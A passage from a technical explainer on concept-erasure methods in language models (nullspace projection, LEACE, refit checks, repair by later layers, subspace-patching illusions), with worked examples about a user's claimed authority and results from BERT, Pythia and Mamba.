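| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions deletes nearly everything. Removing random directions produces almost all of the 87-point drop for grammatical relations, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT needs those relations. The evidence is much better for parts of speech, where the gap between the last two columns is 28 to 44 points. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries only in earlier layers.

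Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they include clear cases where an accurate probe detects something the model's last step doesn't depend on.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the procedure removes more than the target property. After erasing the property, they gave the model its true labels and retrained the word-prediction step. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of part-of-speech information can account for the damage. For grammatical relations it rose only to 73.8%, which means the removal also took other useful information.

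### The refit check

Many experiments delete one direction and then run the model, skipping steps 3 and 4. Jiang points out that a refit check, which trains one fresh probe on the activations after the removal, can show whether the deletion worked.

In Jiang's example $h=(y,y)$, suppose the original probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves

$$h'=(0,y).$$

Removing the first coordinate stops the original probe from working, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without loss. The model's answers collapse if its later layers read the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available. They don't change if those layers read the second coordinate instead, even though the answers then depend entirely on $y$.

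Jiang ran the check on small sequence models, using three formal tasks and five architectures, with four training runs for each combination. For a transformer that tracks nested brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. For a Mamba that tracks parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Jiang reports that refitted probes recovered in every combination of task and architecture. In 58 of the 60 individual runs, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value after one direction was removed, but one of the two exceptions lost a substantial amount.

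So when a refitted probe recovers, neither a drop in the model's accuracy nor an unchanged accuracy settles whether the model needs the concept.

### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection on the same models, removing up to 100 of their 128 dimensions. On parity and a task that combines permutations, nine of the ten model-task pairs lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing random subspaces of equal dimension caused losses of at most 4%. According to the main text, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.0% to 4.9%. That result suggested the information was irrelevant, but it seems to have missed most of the information's importance. The contrast may be smaller, because an appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

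The next table shows results from the same test in two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, with up to 256 of 768 directions removed. The losses are again shares of above-chance accuracy, with the standard deviation over four runs. Chance probe accuracy is 0.50 on parity and 0.09 on brackets.

| Model and task | Probe accuracy after erasure | Loss from erasure | Loss from a random subspace |
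|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.54 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.64 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.42 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.49 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 |

On parity, erasure did far more damage than random removal. The bracket results are harder to interpret, because Pythia already lost 42% of its accuracy when a random third of the layer was deleted. In the small models, Jiang therefore also compared the losses after removing 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% on brackets with erasure and only 4% when the directions were random.

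The random subspaces match the erased ones in dimension but not in how much the activations vary along them. Removing a subspace that holds more of the variation may do more damage, whatever that subspace represents. Jiang matched the variance along single random directions to that along the probe's direction, and removing those random directions did almost no damage. For a whole subspace, a stricter control would apply the same erasure method to shuffled labels, similar to the shuffled-label directions that Shih and colleagues used.

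The erasure was also often incomplete, with a new probe falling to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs. Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the losses from complete erasure, but this holds only if the removal damages nothing else. The problem is clearest in a small LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network). After the erasure, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, but the model had lost 96% of its above-chance accuracy because its fixed output step could no longer use the information that remained. The refit check exposes the same ambiguity for single directions.

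These tasks also make a large loss likely, because the probe predicts parity, which is the answer the model has to give. In most of the parity experiments, the erasure was at or near the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. A doctor's claim is not the answer to a medical question, so the same test for authority might or might not show a large loss.

In one run, erasing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy but didn't reduce a Mamba model's accuracy on parity. If the measurement is correct, the model didn't need linearly readable parity at that layer. That would be surprising, because the layer was the last of four, normally followed only by a normalisation step and a linear output. One possible explanation is that normalisation makes information readable that a linear probe can't find, such as the length of the vector. The measurement could also be wrong, so the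 run needs replication before it counts as evidence that a model can do without the information.

### Erasure in one step

Iterative nullspace projection removes many directions because each probe finds only one way to read the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a much simpler condition is enough, namely that the mean activation is the same for every label. No linear predictor can then achieve a lower average penalty than a constant guess, for any convex penalty such as the one in logistic regression. The converse also holds. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average penalty can't be lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by the mean for its label. If those means are equal, the predictor would give the same output for every label, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

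For a yes-or-no concept, projecting out the exact difference of means makes the two class means equal. For example, when $h=(y,y)$, the difference of means points along $(1,1)$, and removing that direction leaves $(0,0)$. Jiang's result therefore doesn't carry over directly to difference-of-means directions, because Jiang's probes used logistic regression.

The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), also equalises the means, but with the smallest average squared change to the activations. With two labels, its formula reduces to

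$$h'=h-\frac{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The fraction uses a filter to estimate how much of the concept the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along the pattern $d$.

The earlier formality example shows how the methods differ. The activation is $(s+n,\,n)$, where $s=\pm1$ is the doctor claim and $n$ is formality.

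| Removal | Activation afterwards | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter direction (1, −1) | $(n+s/2,\ n+s/2)$ | 69% | 0.5 |
| Filter direction, then (1, 1) from a second round | $(0,\ 0)$ | 50% | 3 |
| Difference of means (1, 0) | $(0,\ n)$ | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | $(n,\ n)$ | 50% | 1 |

Deleting the filter direction changes the activation least but leaves the claim partly readable. A second round of nullspace projection removes the rest of the claim but also destroys formality. LEACE removes the claim and leaves formality in both coordinates. If the activations were white and had a mean of zero, the filter and the difference of means would point in the same direction, and a single projection would be enough to remove the claim. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, removing a steering direction is a special case of LEACE.

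The difference can be large in real models. LEACE removed part of speech from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and left the property partly readable. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. LEACE did the most damage at layer 11 and nullspace projection at layer 6, so some of the damage from nullspace projection probably came from deleting unrelated information.

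#### Errors in the means

The guarantee applies to the true means, but a researcher has to estimate them. Suppose authority shifts activations by 6 along one direction, and each of 4,096 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 2. With 500 prompts per group, the estimated difference of means contains noise with a length of about 8, so its cosine with the true direction is 0.6. After the researcher deletes the estimated direction, a well-fitted probe can still classify 89% of new prompts correctly, compared with 93% before. The problem is less severe for real activations because they vary in fewer dimensions.

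The refit check therefore needs prompts that the researcher didn't use to compute the direction. Cross-validation on the original prompts can even give an accuracy below chance. After the removal, the two groups have equal means over all of those prompts, so any difference between their means in the training folds has the opposite sign in the test fold.

#### What equal means leave behind

Equal means don't hide the concept from every test. In the earlier example with tone, the activation is $(s,t)$, and the tone $t$ equals the claim $s$ in 80% of prompts. Deleting the difference of means, $(1,0.6)$, leaves only one varying quantity, which is proportional to $t-0.6s$:

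| | Confident | Tentative |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Not a doctor | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Both groups have a mean of zero, because four in five doctors are confident and four in five of the others are tentative. A threshold of zero still classifies 80% of the prompts correctly, and the AUROC is 0.64. Logistic regression wouldn't find this threshold, because its penalty for the large errors on the remaining 20% outweighs the gain from the other 80%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the group means are equal.

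A nonlinear classifier can still find information when the group means are equal. For example, if doctor prompts score 2 or −2 equally often along a direction and all others score 0, both groups average 0, but the squared score separates them perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated. Jiang cites earlier research in which an erasure that blocked one nonlinear classifier didn't block another.

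### Removal after detection and steering

A researcher whose direction detects a concept and steers behaviour might also test removing it, on the grounds that only removal can show whether the model uses the direction. This test reveals failures that the detection and steering tests miss. In the formality example, the direction $(1,-1)$ detects the claim perfectly, and adding it raises $s$. Suppose the model treats the user as a doctor whenever the first coordinate is positive. It is then right in 84% of prompts, and still right in 69% after $(1,-1)$ is removed, so removing the direction would be a poor way to stop the model from responding to the claim.

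But a change in behaviour after removal doesn't prove that the model needed the direction's concept. In the tone example, suppose the model again bases its answers on the first coordinate, which contains only the claim. Deleting $(1,0.6)$ turns this coordinate into $0.26s-0.44t$. Its value for a confident doctor is now −0.18, so the model treats most doctors as if they weren't doctors, and most other users as if they were. The removal has added tone to the coordinate and reversed the behaviour instead of making it neutral. Measuring only whether the answers changed would not distinguish this reversal from a successful removal.

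The result of the refit check affects how to read a removal experiment:

| | A refitted probe is at chance | A refitted probe recovers |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour changes** | The model probably relied on the erased information, if matched controls do much less damage | Later layers are sensitive to this direction, but the model may not need the concept |
| **Behaviour stays the same** | The model doesn't need the information in linear form at this layer, unless later layers restore it | The model may still use the concept along other directions |

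The same reading applies to the authority results. When Kumar and Chopra removed their direction, the number of wrong answers fell sharply in four models, which shows that those models are sensitive to it. Showing that they also need the endorsement in linear form would require showing that a new probe can no longer detect it. Even with exact means, a new probe might still detect it, because their direction averages over true and false endorsements. Removing that direction from false endorsements can leave the part that represents falsehood, which a new probe could use to separate these prompts from neutral ones.

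### Repair by later layers

A refit check at the layer of the removal can also miss information that later layers restore. Suppose a researcher erases the doctor claim at the last position after layer 12. Attention in layer 13 can copy it back from the word "doctor", whose activation still contains it. The model then answers as before, although the erasure at layer 12 was complete.

Elazar and colleagues measured this kind of recovery in BERT. They erased coarse part-of-speech information at one layer and fitted new probes at later layers. When BERT could see the word being classified, erasing at one of the first seven layers made later probes only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, while erasing at the upper layers made them 17 to 46 points less accurate. When the word was hidden, probes after an erasure at the second layer reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for guessing.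 Some of the recovery may come from information that was never erased, because the erasure removes only linear information and later layers can turn what remains into a form that a linear probe can read.

Other components can also take over from a disabled one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some normally inactive components become active when another is disabled. Intervening on a single component can then have little effect even though the model normally relies on it.

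One solution is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits and applies an erasure at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and repeats. Fitting all the erasures on the unedited model wouldn't work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. Nullspace projection is too destructive for this, because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

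*LEACE* erases part of speech from seven language models and measures their prediction error in bits per byte of text. LLaMA-7B's error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. A simpler method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech. LEACE also seems to have done unintended damage in some models. Pythia-12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, but losing only grammatical categories should not raise it above 2.66, the error of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies.

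### Activating a dormant direction

Repair can hide a real dependence, but an intervention can also create one that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov and colleagues studied subspace patching, which Shih and colleagues used to exchange probe scores between high- and low-authority prompts.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation differs between doctor and patient prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate could change the model's answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The doctor prompt has the activation $(2,0)$ and the patient prompt has $(-2,0)$. A researcher now copies the doctor's score along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ into the patient prompt:

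$$(-2,0)+\big(\sqrt2-(-\sqrt2)\big)\,v=(-2,0)+(2,2)=(0,2).$$

The second coordinate is now 2, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer changes as if the model had read the doctor's claim. Replacing the whole activation with the doctor's gives $(2,0)$, so the second coordinate stays at 0 and the answer does not change.

Projection removal can have the same effect. Deleting $v$ turns the doctor's activation into $(1,-1)$ and the patient's into $(-1,1)$. The second coordinate now depends on the claim, so the answers may change even though the model didn't use the claim at this point before the removal. This is another reason not to treat a large effect of removal as proof of necessity.

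Makelov and colleagues studied a task where a model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They used an optimisation method to find a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation slightly increased it, by 8%.

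Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion. An MLP's hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through an output matrix that maps many directions to zero, so disconnected directions are easy to find in those activations. For the same task, they also found a direction they consider faithful to the model's computation, and supported this with experiments beyond the patch.

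Comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole activation is a useful but inconclusive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the whole activation at its location. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

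Researchers also disagree about whether these effects are illusions. Makelov and colleagues describe an equivalent interpretation, in which a layer contains two subspaces that carry the same information and normally cancel each other, and the patch changes only one. They find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in a published reply, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that the effects can still be meaningful.
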